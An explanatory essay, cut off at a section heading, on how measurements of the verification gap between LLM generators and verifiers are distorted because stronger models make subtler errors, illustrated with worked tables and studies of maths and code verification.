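# Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch, and how this distorts measurements of the verification gap

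## What a verification gap measures, and what changes when the generator improves

A verification gap is the difference between how well a language model produces answers and how well a model can judge whether answers are right. Measuring one takes a generator, the model that produces the answers, and a verifier, the model or person that judges them. A single model can do both jobs by checking its own work. A positive gap means that judging goes better than producing, which most people would expect from everyday life. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) gives the example that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. Similarly, a football crowd can tell which side is winning, though hardly anyone in it could play at that level.

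Much of the interest in the gap comes from the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors could not do themselves. Leike, defending OpenAI's approach to this problem, argued that if evaluating is easier than generating, people with AI assistance have an advantage over comparably smart AI generators and could keep supplying training signals for harder and harder tasks. The gap also matters for self-improvement, where a model writes many answers, checks them, and trains on the ones that pass. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the gap as largely determining whether this works. Both plans look better if the gap widens as models grow and worse if it narrows, so the trend across model sizes matters more than any single measurement, though it is also harder to measure.

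Sudoku is a computational example of the asymmetry. The solver has to complete a partly filled nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, which can be tough. Checking a finished grid only takes a scan through the rows, columns and boxes, as the mathematician Anthony Bonato notes in *The P vs NP problem*. There are 27 of those to scan, and the checker should also make sure that the solver didn't change the printed digits. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify efficiently, and P is the class of problems it can also solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, but nobody has proved it, and Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* says the asymmetry between finding and verifying could still turn out to be illusory.

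Outside such formal problems, the asymmetry is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Leike himself gives two: writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than working out whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. The phrase "verification gap" also covers different things. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual gaps (recognising that Paris is the capital of France without being able to recall it) from computational gaps, such as Sudoku, and aesthetic gaps (recognising great prose without being able to write it). There is no particular reason for the three to grow or shrink together.

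Sudoku is also unusual because the 27 scans find every mistake, however skilled the person who filled in the grid. A language model that checks a page of mathematical reasoning usually has no such procedure. It reads the solution, perhaps works through the problem itself, and gives a verdict. It misses some errors, and which ones it misses depends on what they look like.

### Scoring a verifier on 100 answers

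Suppose a generator answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. A verifier then sees each problem and the generator's answer, but not the answer key, and accepts or rejects that answer.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of all the generator's answers that are correct, here 60%, and it depends only on the generator. The **recognition rate** is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 54 of 60, or 90%. The **detection rate** is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 30 of 40, or 75%. The **false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 10 of 40, or 25%, which equals one minus the detection rate. In research papers, the last three are usually called the true positive rate (TPR), true negative rate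 (TNR) and false positive rate (FPR), respectively.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the recognition rate and the detection rate, which is 82.5% in this table. Plain accuracy, the share of all 100 verdicts that match the key, is 84%, but it is easy to inflate. A verifier that accepts every answer would match the key on 60 of these 100, and on 95 if the generator were right 95% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases, because its recognition rate is 100% and its detection rate is 0%.

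A verification gap has to compare judging with producing, so none of these rates is a gap by itself. One common measure is how much the verifier improves the pool of answers. Of the 64 answers it accepted, 54 are correct, or 84%, compared with 60% before checking. The difference of about 24 percentage points is the absolute gap. Other formulas can rank the same models differently.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) uses the same three rates and counts a response as correct if its final answer matches the key. This convention makes large-scale scoring possible, but a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct, and a verifier that rejects it for that reasoning is marked wrong.

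### Two wrong solutions to one problem

The detection rate of 75% is an average over 40 wrong answers, some of which take much more work to reject than others. Zhou and colleagues give a pair of examples. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even.

There are 36 equally likely pairs of choices. In one pair, both people choose 2, and the sum is even. In ten pairs, exactly one of them chooses 2, and the sum is odd. In the remaining 25 pairs, both choose an odd prime, and the sum is even. The sum is therefore even in 26 of the 36 pairs, so the answer is 13/18.

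Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, set out these three cases correctly, including the fact that the middle one gives an odd sum. It then added up all three:

> 1/36 + 10/36 + 25/36 = 36/36 = 1

It concluded that the sum is always even. A checker can reject this without knowing the right answer by comparing two passages of the solution, one stating that 2 plus an odd prime is odd and another denying that the sum can be odd. Someone who skipped the reasoning could still refute the conclusion with a single example, such as 2 + 3 = 5.

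GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, made a different mistake. It stated correctly that a sum is even when both numbers are even or both are odd. It then reasoned that, because 2 is the only even prime, both numbers would have to be odd, and finished the count on that basis:

> (5 × 5) / (6 × 6) = 25/36

Everything after the slip follows from it, and no later line contradicts an earlier one the way "this case gives an odd sum" contradicts "odd sums are impossible". The result, 25/36 or about 0.69, also looks reasonable because it is close to the right answer of about 0.72.

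A checker who wants to reject GPT-4o's solution has to notice that it omits the case where Paul and Jesse both choose 2. Checking whether each line sounds right probably won't reveal the omission, because "there is only one even prime" is true and the wrong inference from it is a natural one. The checker could solve the problem independently and compare answers, but then checking takes about as much work as producing, and the verifier loses much of its supposed advantage. A quicker way is to count the odd sums as well. There are ten, and 25 + 10 is 35, one short of the 36 pairs. That takes a few seconds, but the checker has to think of doing it, and nothing in the solution suggests it.

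GPT-4o's mistake is a **subtle error**, which here means an error that a given verifier is unlikely to notice. Whether an error is subtle therefore depends on the verifier. A ten-line program that lists all 36 pairs would reject both solutions instantly, so neither error is subtle for that program. An error that one model overlooks may be obvious to a model with different training, or to a person who recently made the same mistake.

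### The confound

A verification score therefore depends on both the verifier and the errors it has to judge. A stronger generator makes different errors, so the score can change even when the verifier has not, which confounds measurements of the verification gap.

The table of 100 answers can illustrate this. Suppose that 30 of the 40 wrong answers contain obvious errors, like Llama's contradiction, and ten contain subtle ones. The verifier rejects 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, which makes 27 + 3 = 30 rejections, or the same 75% as before. Now suppose a stronger generator gets 80 problems right instead of 60, and the errors it avoids are all obvious ones, so ten obvious and ten subtle errors remain. Pairing each generator with a better verifier, which rejects every obvious error and half of the subtle ones, gives two more combinations.

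| Generator's wrong answers | Verifier | Obvious errors rejected | Subtle errors rejected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker generator: 30 obvious, 10 subtle | Original | 27 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 75% |
| Stronger generator: 10 obvious, 10 subtle | Original | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% |
| Weaker generator: 30 obvious, 10 subtle | Better | 30 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 87.5% |
| Stronger generator: 10 obvious, 10 subtle | Better | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 75% |

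The original verifier's score falls from 75% to 60%, although it is no worse at catching either kind of error. If each new model checks its own answers, the verifier and generator change together, and the published scores would be 75% for both the old and new models. A reader would naturally conclude that checking ability had not improved, although the new verifier is better at catching both kinds of error. If it had caught four of the ten subtle errors instead of five, it would have scored 70%, and the same reader would have reported a decline.

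Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, builds the point into a formal model. He treats the chance of false acceptance as a property of each wrong answer and not as a constant of the verifier. Write *a*(*e*) for the probability that a given verifier accepts the wrong answer *e*. The false acceptance rate is then the average of *a*(*e*) over the errors that the generator actually makes:

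> false acceptance rate = average of *a*(*e*) over the generator's wrong answers

For the original verifier above, *a*(*e*) is 0.1 for an obvious error and 0.7 for a subtle one. Its average is 25% over 30 obvious and ten subtle errors, and 40% over ten of each. The verifier's *a* is the same in both cases, and the average changes only because the generator produces a different mix of errors.

Medical testing has the same difficulty. The sensitivity of a diagnostic test is the share of ill people it flags, just as the detection rate is the share of errors a verifier flags. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, consider a hypothetical tongue-swab test for tuberculosis that gives a positive result once the bacteria in a person's airways pass a certain level. By their estimates, it would catch 33% of all cases in the general population,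 55% of cases among people with a cough, and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. The swab is the same in each group, and the figure doubles only because people with worse symptoms tend to carry more bacteria. Kendall and colleagues conclude that the true characteristic of a test is its threshold of detectability, and that a percentage only has meaning for a stated population. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* makes the same point about testing for a stomach infection. Moving from a weak generator to a strong one is like moving the swab from clinic patients to the general population, where cases are milder.

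The parallel is imperfect because the swab measures bacterial load directly on a single scale, and nobody has a comparable scale for how subtle a reasoning mistake is. Someone measuring a verification gap usually cannot sort the wrong answers into obvious and subtle beforehand, as the table above does, so they see only the last column.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that as models improve, verifiers get better, but the remaining errors may become harder to find. This is plausible because a model has the best chance of avoiding the mistakes it can easily recognise, so a more capable generator should stop making obvious errors first. Song and colleagues similarly consider the few incorrect responses of a 99% accurate generator "likely to be very subtle".

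That is an expectation about generators, and arithmetic does not guarantee it. If the stronger generator in the example had halved both kinds of error, leaving 15 obvious and five subtle, the original verifier would still have scored 75%. If it had mostly removed subtle errors, the score would have risen. The confound arises only when the mix of errors changes, and experiments are needed to measure the direction and size of that change.

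### The choices in a measurement

Anyone measuring a verification gap has to choose the problems, the source of the wrong answers, the verifier, the score and the range of models. The source of the wrong answers matters even for simple facts. Davidson and colleagues point out that a verifier asked about the French capital can reject "Banana" far more easily than "London". In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide verifiers into the generator itself, other models from the same family and unrelated models. The score can be a detection rate, balanced accuracy or one of the gap formulas. The range of models matters because a trend across three small models may not continue to large ones, and a generator that makes almost no mistakes leaves a verifier with almost nothing to detect.

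## Testing whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch

To test whether a stronger generator makes subtler errors, an experimenter has to change the generator while keeping the verifier fixed. A crossed grid does this for many models at once by having every verifier check every generator's answers. If each row is a verifier and each column is a generator, only the answers change along a row, and only the verifier changes down a column. A researcher who has each model check only its own answers gets just the diagonal, where both change at once, as in the invented example whose score stayed at 75%.

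In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models both answer problems and verify answers, pairing every answering model with every verifier. The resulting 15-by-15 grid is much larger than an earlier one by Song and colleagues. The models are GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The 4,444 problems come from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge, and 901 requiring reasoning in ordinary language. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, producing more than four million answers in total. The verifiers judged eight of each model's 64 answers to a problem, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of both.

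Strong and weak generators fail on different problems, which makes their errors hard to compare. A strong model gets most grade-school problems right, so its mistakes come mainly from hard problems, and a verifier might miss them simply because the problems are hard. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed detection rates only on problems that all 15 generators had answered incorrectly at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, so that every generator contributed the same number of mistakes on the same problems, and averaged the results over eight such draws. For recognition rates, they used the problems that every generator had solved at least once.

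The 64 attempts make this filter workable, because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 5% chance of failing it in one attempt but a 96% chance of failing it at least once in 64. The filter still excludes any problem that some model never got wrong, so the detection rates cover only mistakes on problems that every model failed at least once.

As the generators got stronger, recognition rates, most of them already above 70%, rose gradually toward 100%, while detection rates fell sharply. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong maths answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Detection rates fell in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier.

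As a result, checking helps weaker generators more. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference shrank to 2.5 points.

### What the errors look like

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to how mistakes fit with the rest of a solution. Weak generators contradict themselves, while strong ones make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. In the example of Paul and Jesse's primes, the verifier was Qwen2.5-72B. It rejected Llama's solution, pointed out that the sum included a case with an odd total, and worked out the right answer of 13/18. When it checked GPT-4o's solution to the same problem, it repeated the solution's claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted 25/36, even though it was clearly able to solve the problem.

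Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors: self-contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or elementary facts, and solutions that never reach a final answer. The share of wrong answers with such errors fell as the generators got stronger.

Errors in code can also become harder to catch as models improve. In 2018, AI safety researchers published an experiment in which two programs argue over which digit an image shows, one of them lying, in front of a judge that sees only six pixels. When successive OpenAI models tried to reproduce it, GPT-3's code soon stopped making sense, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholder functions where the difficult parts belonged. Anyone who opens the file can see these problems. The code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right, but a reviewer would have to understand the game to notice errors such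 as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate. From GPT-5 on, most attempts worked. This example covers only one task, with three attempts per model, so it illustrates the change but is too small to measure it.

The count of surface errors supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because it shows only that surface errors and detection rates fall together as generators improve. A more direct test would sort the wrong answers by type and check whether verifiers reject self-contradictory answers equally often regardless of which model wrote them.

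Using GPT-4.1-mini for the count is also somewhat circular, because it acts as a verifier itself. If polish makes errors harder for verifiers to catch, it may also make GPT-4.1-mini miss contradictions, and the decline in surface errors would then look steeper than it is. GPT-4.1-mini was told that every answer was wrong, which should reduce this problem.

### Other verifiers and prompts

The decline in error detection also appeared with other verifiers. Zhou and colleagues tried two reasoning versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before giving a verdict. Both detected errors from stronger generators less often, although their detection rates fell to middling levels rather than the low levels seen with ordinary models. Qwen3-235B, more than three times the size of any open model in the grid, showed the same decline on the maths problems.

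They also tried two other prompts with Qwen2.5-72B, one telling it to grade the solution step by step and the other telling it to solve the problem first and use its own solution as the reference. With both prompts, detection still fell as generators got stronger. This is surprising for the solve-first prompt, because a verifier that compares final answers shouldn't be affected by how polished the reasoning is. Perhaps a strong generator's wrong answers tend to be tempting ones, such as 25/36, that the verifier also reaches by itself. Or the verifier may copy the generator's solution, which it can see while solving the problem.

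There is some evidence that verifiers copy faulty reasoning from the proofs they check. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Among the flawed proofs that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had accepted, they found cases where it had reproduced the faulty reasoning and declared it valid, and others where it had made up an argument that was missing from the proof.

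Naik and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that counter these habits. One tells the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. With a set of 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors, counting an error as found if any of the prompts exposed it. With the strictest single prompt, it found 108. Some of the prompts also led to false alarms, with up to 37% of correct proofs rejected. An error can therefore be hard for a model to catch under one prompt and fairly easy for the same model under another. Zhou and colleagues' results with three prompts suggest that the decline across generators persists when the prompt changes, but none of their prompts was as targeted as these.

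### Subtler errors or more lenient verifiers

The drop from 68% to 17% is a poor estimate of the effect of generator strength alone, and may overstate it. The two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, come from different companies, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, is an earlier model from the same family as the stronger generator, so it may be more likely to accept answers that resemble its own. Such a bias can't explain the whole pattern, because nearly every verifier shows the decline and only six of the 15 are Qwen models.

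*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a cleaner pair of generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which differ mainly in size. The verifiers are 19 reward models, which score each answer instead of giving a verdict, so the user has to choose a threshold above which to accept. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's, as Zhou and colleagues' result would predict. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, about as many as chance would produce.

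To see how this can happen, suppose a reward model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the stronger generator's right and wrong answers both score one point higher on average than the weaker generator's.

| | Average score, correct answers | Average score, wrong answers | Threshold | Recognition rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker generator | 7 | 5 | 5.72 | 90% | 76% |
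| Stronger generator, same threshold | 8 | 6 | 5.72 | 99% | 39% |
| Stronger generator, new threshold | 8 | 6 | 6.72 | 90% | 76% |

Correct answers score two points higher than wrong ones for both generators, so the reward model distinguishes them equally well in each case. The detection rate halves only because the stronger generator's correct and wrong answers both score higher. The recognition rate barely changes because it is already close to its maximum.

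Zhou and colleagues also found slightly higher recognition with much lower detection. On the same bell-curve assumption, a general shift toward accepting answers that was large enough to cut detection from 68% to 17% would raise recognition from, say, 85% to 99%. That fits with recognition rates that start above 70% and approach 100%. The grid therefore shows that verifiers miss more of a strong generator's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether this is because those mistakes are harder to tell from correct answers or because verifiers are more lenient toward everything the generator writes.

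Whether a verifier has become more lenient or the errors really look more like correct answers matters a lot when measuring a verification gap. A shift in leniency can make checking ability seem to decline when a different threshold would restore it, but no threshold helps if the errors look more like correct answers. The distinction hardly matters to someone who relies on a verifier that only answers "correct" or "incorrect", because there is no threshold to adjust and the mistakes get through either way. I'd be wary of extending Iyengar's result to all verifiers, because it comes from two older Llama models on one maths benchmark, and a language model that reasons its way to a verdict may behave differently from a reward model.

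In programming benchmarks, the verifier is a fixed set of tests, so leniency can't affect its verdicts. Iyengar measured how often programs that fail an extended set of tests pass the benchmark's original, shorter set. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, this false acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 generators, the more accurate ones tended to have higher false acceptance rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 for ten generators on MBPP, another programming benchmark.

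Confident wording and neat layout don't affect test results, so the stronger models' mistakes must differ in substance. Their programs most likely handle ordinary inputs correctly and fail only on unusual ones that the original tests don't cover. Part of the rise may also come from differences in which problems the models fail. GPT-4o fails far fewer problems than Vicuna-7B, and the ones it still fails may have the weakest tests.

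### Proofs by frontier models

All 15 generators in Zhou and colleagues' grid are weak by the standards of late 2026. The evidence on stronger models comes mostly from mathematical proofs, which usually have no answer key, so people have to find the mistakes. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, spent more than 500 hours marking every step as right or wrong, and found 780 errors.

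Each of the three models then checked the steps written by all three. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest at writing proofs, with only four flawless solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for every verifier to catch. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more flawless solutions. So among strong models, the better generator's errors aren't necessarily harder to catch.

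The scoring may also exaggerate how easy Sonnet 4's errors are to catch. Pandit and colleagues mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even when the step itself is fine. A verifier that detects an early mistake can therefore reject the later steps that build on it, and each rejection counts as a catch. Sonnet 4 writes the most steps and gets the smallest share of them right, so it probably produces the longest runs of such steps. The three generators also fail on partly different problems, which the filter in the larger grid was meant to prevent.

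The verifiers themselves differ enormously. These are the results for five of the 29 that Pandit and colleagues tested, on the solutions of all three generators together:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 91% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 59% | 26% |
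| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 32% | 10% |

Most of these errors are subtle for GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-72B but not for GPT-5. The weaker verifiers fail because they approve almost everything, which also gives them high recognition rates. GPT-5 rejects 94% of the flawed solutions, but a rejection counts even if it is based on the wrong step. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the first wrong step, it identified it correctly in 63% of the flawed solutions. The 14% for GPT-4.1 is another reason for caution about the surface-error analysis, which relied on a smaller model from the same family, although looking for a contradiction is a narrower task than judging an olympiad proof.

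The mix of errors has kept changing with newer models. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares failed proofs by GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting with those by a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Errors in the reasoning make up 46% of the weaker model's failures and 28% of GPT-5.5's, while errors in the overall strategy make up 27% and 44%. When the same two models act as verifiers, reasoning and structural errors account for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs they wrongly accept. These results don't support the idea that strategic errors are harder to catch, but they also depend on how many errors of each kind the verifiers saw, which the count of misses doesn't show.

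GPT-5.5 makes relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but misses many such errors in proofs it checks. Avoiding a kind of mistake and spotting it seem to be partly separate skills, which weakens the argument that a model's remaining errors are simply the ones it can't recognise. GPT-5.5 is still better at catching errors than the weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepting 112 invalid proofs compared with 251. Some of this difference is due to strictness, since GPT-5.5 also rejects 95 valid proofs, while the weaker model rejects only 17.

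Current models still miss many errors in research-level mathematics. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 16 AI-written proofs for problems from mathematicians' own research, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs as written. It found 66% when a model first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks with explicit premises and conclusions, and each block was then checked separately. Running the plain check several times and pooling the objections barely helped, which suggests that GPT-5.5 misses the same errors every time rather than by chance.

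The 54% may reflect harder mathematics as well as subtler errors from frontier models. Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. It missed about 40% of those errors after eight rounds of checking, with or without the rewriting. On the olympiad proofs from *Hard2Verify*, the same model found around 90% of the wrong steps in eight rounds. Errors in research mathematics are evidently hard to find even when mathematicians make them, so a low detection rate on AI research proofs doesn't show that stronger generators make errors harder to catch. Testing that would require weaker and stronger models' attempts at the same research problems, and the weaker models' attempts may be too poor for a useful comparison.

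As with olympiad proofs, the results depend on how the verifier checks. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted flawed research-level proofs when it judged them whole, and a simple sentence-by-sentence check did no better. A stricter procedure, which has to confirm each suspected flaw, found the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts reviewed proofs that a language model had accepted. In a sample of 44 proofs, they agreed with 67% to 83% of the acceptances, depending on the generator. Because the experts didn't review the proofs that the model had rejected, these figures give the share of accepted proofs that are sound, not the share of flawed proofs that the model caught.

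Human graders also miss errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) includes a manual review of olympiad proofs that human graders had marked correct and AI verifiers had rejected. When the verifier was GPT-5-mini or a stronger model, most of the rejections reviewed had identified a real and critical error. When graders mark a flawed proof correct, the benchmark counts a verifier as wrong for rejecting it and right for accepting it. The proof is also left out of the detection rate, which covers only proofs that graders marked wrong. If stronger generators make more errors that human graders miss, detection rates on their proofs will be too high, and the measured decline in detection will be smaller than the real one.

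## Choosing the problems and the wrong answers

A strong generator's mistakes come mainly from hard problems. If a verifier misses a larger share of errors on hard problems, its detection rate falls as the generator improves, even if strong and weak generators' errors on the same problem are equally easy to detect.

Suppose a test has 800 easy problems and 200 hard ones. A verifier rejects 80% of the wrong answers to easy problems and 40% of the wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model produced them. A weak generator gets 60% of the problems right, and a strong one gets 90%.

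| Generator | Wrong answers, easy problems | Wrong answers, hard problems | Rejected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 280 (70%) | 120 (30%) | 224 + 48 = 272 of 400 | 68% |
| Strong | 10 (10%) | 90 (90%) | 8 + 36 = 44 of 100 | 44% |

The detection rate is 24 points lower for the strong generator, although its errors are no subtler than the weak one's on any problem in the test. Anyone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the strong generator's errors were subtler. Reporting easy and hard problems separately would prevent this mistake, because the verifier catches 80% of errors on easy problems and 40% on hard ones for both generators.

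### Whether hard problems hide errors

The example assumes that verifiers miss more errors on hard problems, but Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this in their grid of 15 models. They scored each problem by the average share of attempts that the models got right, and used the scores to sort the problems into four equal groups. Recognition rates rose steadily as the problems got easier, but detection rates showed no clear trend, rising for some verifiers and falling for others.

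Verifiers are worse at recognizing correct answers to hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. When Bob chooses, his bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. Returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the answer is 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right, but GPT-4o rejected its answer after deciding that Bob had to return one particular ball and somehow getting 1/5. Among GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, 39.1% contained a solving mistake of this kind.

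A bad reference answer does much less damage to the detection rate. A verifier whose reference answer is incorrectly 1/5 will still reject the wrong answers 1/4 and 2/5, though only because they differ from 1/5. It accepts a wrong answer only if the generator also arrived at 1/5. This protection is weaker in multiple-choice tests. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest logic questions in their study.

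Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so most of the wrong answers there come from weak generators, whose errors verifiers catch more often. This alone should raise the detection rate on easy problems. If the trend is flat anyway, errors by the same generator may be slightly easier to catch on hard problems than on easy ones.

Reasoning models behave more like the verifier in the example. Zhou and colleagues' two reasoning verifiers detected errors more often as problems got easier in all three subject areas, though weak generators' errors may explain some of this. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, also found that reasoning models were worse at grading flawed solutions to competition problems than to grade-school ones. Most current verifiers are reasoning models, so selection is probably a bigger threat to new measurements than the results for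 ordinary verifiers suggest.

### Comparing generators on the same problems

Comparing generators only on problems that all of them have failed, as Zhou and colleagues did, removes this effect. If the shared set in the example contained 50 easy and 50 hard problems, the verifier would reject 60 of the 100 wrong answers from either generator. Detection in Zhou and colleagues' grid fell steeply even on shared problems, so a shift toward harder problems can't explain the decline.

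However, people often want to know more than the matched rate measures. In the example, 60% is the right figure for comparing how subtle the two generators' errors are, but the verifier catches only 44% of the strong generator's mistakes on the whole test. Both numbers are worth publishing, and a paper that gives only one should make clear which it is.

Using the same problems for both generators also doesn't ensure that their wrong answers come from similar attempts. A wrong answer is an unusual lapse for a generator that solves the problem 95% of the time, but a typical attempt for one that solves it 5% of the time. This may make the wrong answers differ, in addition to any general difference in how the models reason. Matching on success rate too would be better, but generators of very different strength seldom have the same success rate on the same problem.

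Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. If the key is wrong, a strong generator that gives the true answer every time appears to fail every time, and a verifier's acceptance of that answer counts as a false acceptance.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 problems have wrong answer keys, and both a weak and a strong generator answer those 20 correctly. On the other 980, the weak generator makes 400 real errors and the strong one makes 20. A verifier rejects 70% of real errors and 10% of correct answers. Its measured detection rate is 282 of 420, or 67%, for the weak generator, and 16 of 40, or 40%, for the strong one. The true rate is 70% for both, but the strong generator's measured rate is much lower because half of its supposed errors are correct answers.

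Requiring every generator to have failed a problem keeps nearly all the problems with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them get no credit, and discards many sound problems that strong models always solve. Each generator is then tested on the same number of problems with wrong keys, which helps, but these problems make up a larger share of the test. A strong generator will also give the true answer to them more often than a weak one, so some of the false decline remains.

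Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that label errors had been hiding real model failures. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the results of 114 AI models to flag suspicious items in seven benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmark builders had copied without correction, so using several benchmarks doesn't guarantee independent keys.

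String matching can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by rechecking apparent mismatches with other matching programs and two language models. Rechecking helps when a generator writes 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2, but not when the key itself is wrong.

### Natural and planted errors

A natural error is one that a model makes while trying to get the answer right. An experimenter can instead plant an error in a correct solution, and can then test every verifier on the same set of errors, even after a stronger generator comes out. If a newer verifier finds more of them without raising more false alarms, it is better at finding those errors. However, planted errors may not look like natural ones.

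Planted errors can be far too easy to catch. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) generated student solutions to problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that engineers use in bridges and roofs. They corrupted 163 solutions by flipping signs in the equation that balances the turning forces, and 52 by swapping the labels for tension and compression. A model had to say that the work was wrong and name the first wrong step. Thirteen models succeeded in 90.4% to 100% of cases, though their accuracy at solving the problems ranged from 64.5% to 97%.

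Apostolakis and colleagues call these detection rates an upper bound, because real student work is often handwritten, skips steps and contains several errors at once. The design also makes high scores easy to get, because the flipped sign is always in step 1. A model that always answered "wrong, step 1" would score 100% on those 163 solutions. Correct solutions would expose such a model, but the experiment showed them only with a message from a student insisting that the work was wrong. Under that pressure, GLM-5.3-Flash confirmed 46.5% of the correct solutions. Without a neutral question about correct work, the experiment provides no fair recognition rate to compare with the detection rates.

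The same model can score near the ceiling of a planted-error benchmark or far below it, depending on whether the planted errors change the final answer. Sun and colleagues planted flaws that left the answer correct, by shuffling the steps, deleting one, removing a premise from the problem, or replacing the argument with a circular one. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of these flaws, and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, caught 83.4%. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model caught at least 97.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to models working out the answer, seeing that it matches the one given, and then approving or excusing the reasoning.

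Some of the planted flaws are also debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and similar nonsense, but it also states that doubling 20 to get the number of cars completes the set of 60. GPT-6 Astra treated that sentence as equivalent to an equation and gave the solution full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as a missed flaw because the student never derived the answer. A lenient teacher might agree with GPT-6 Astra, since 20 trucks and 40 cars do make 60 vehicles.

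#### Errors planted by different models

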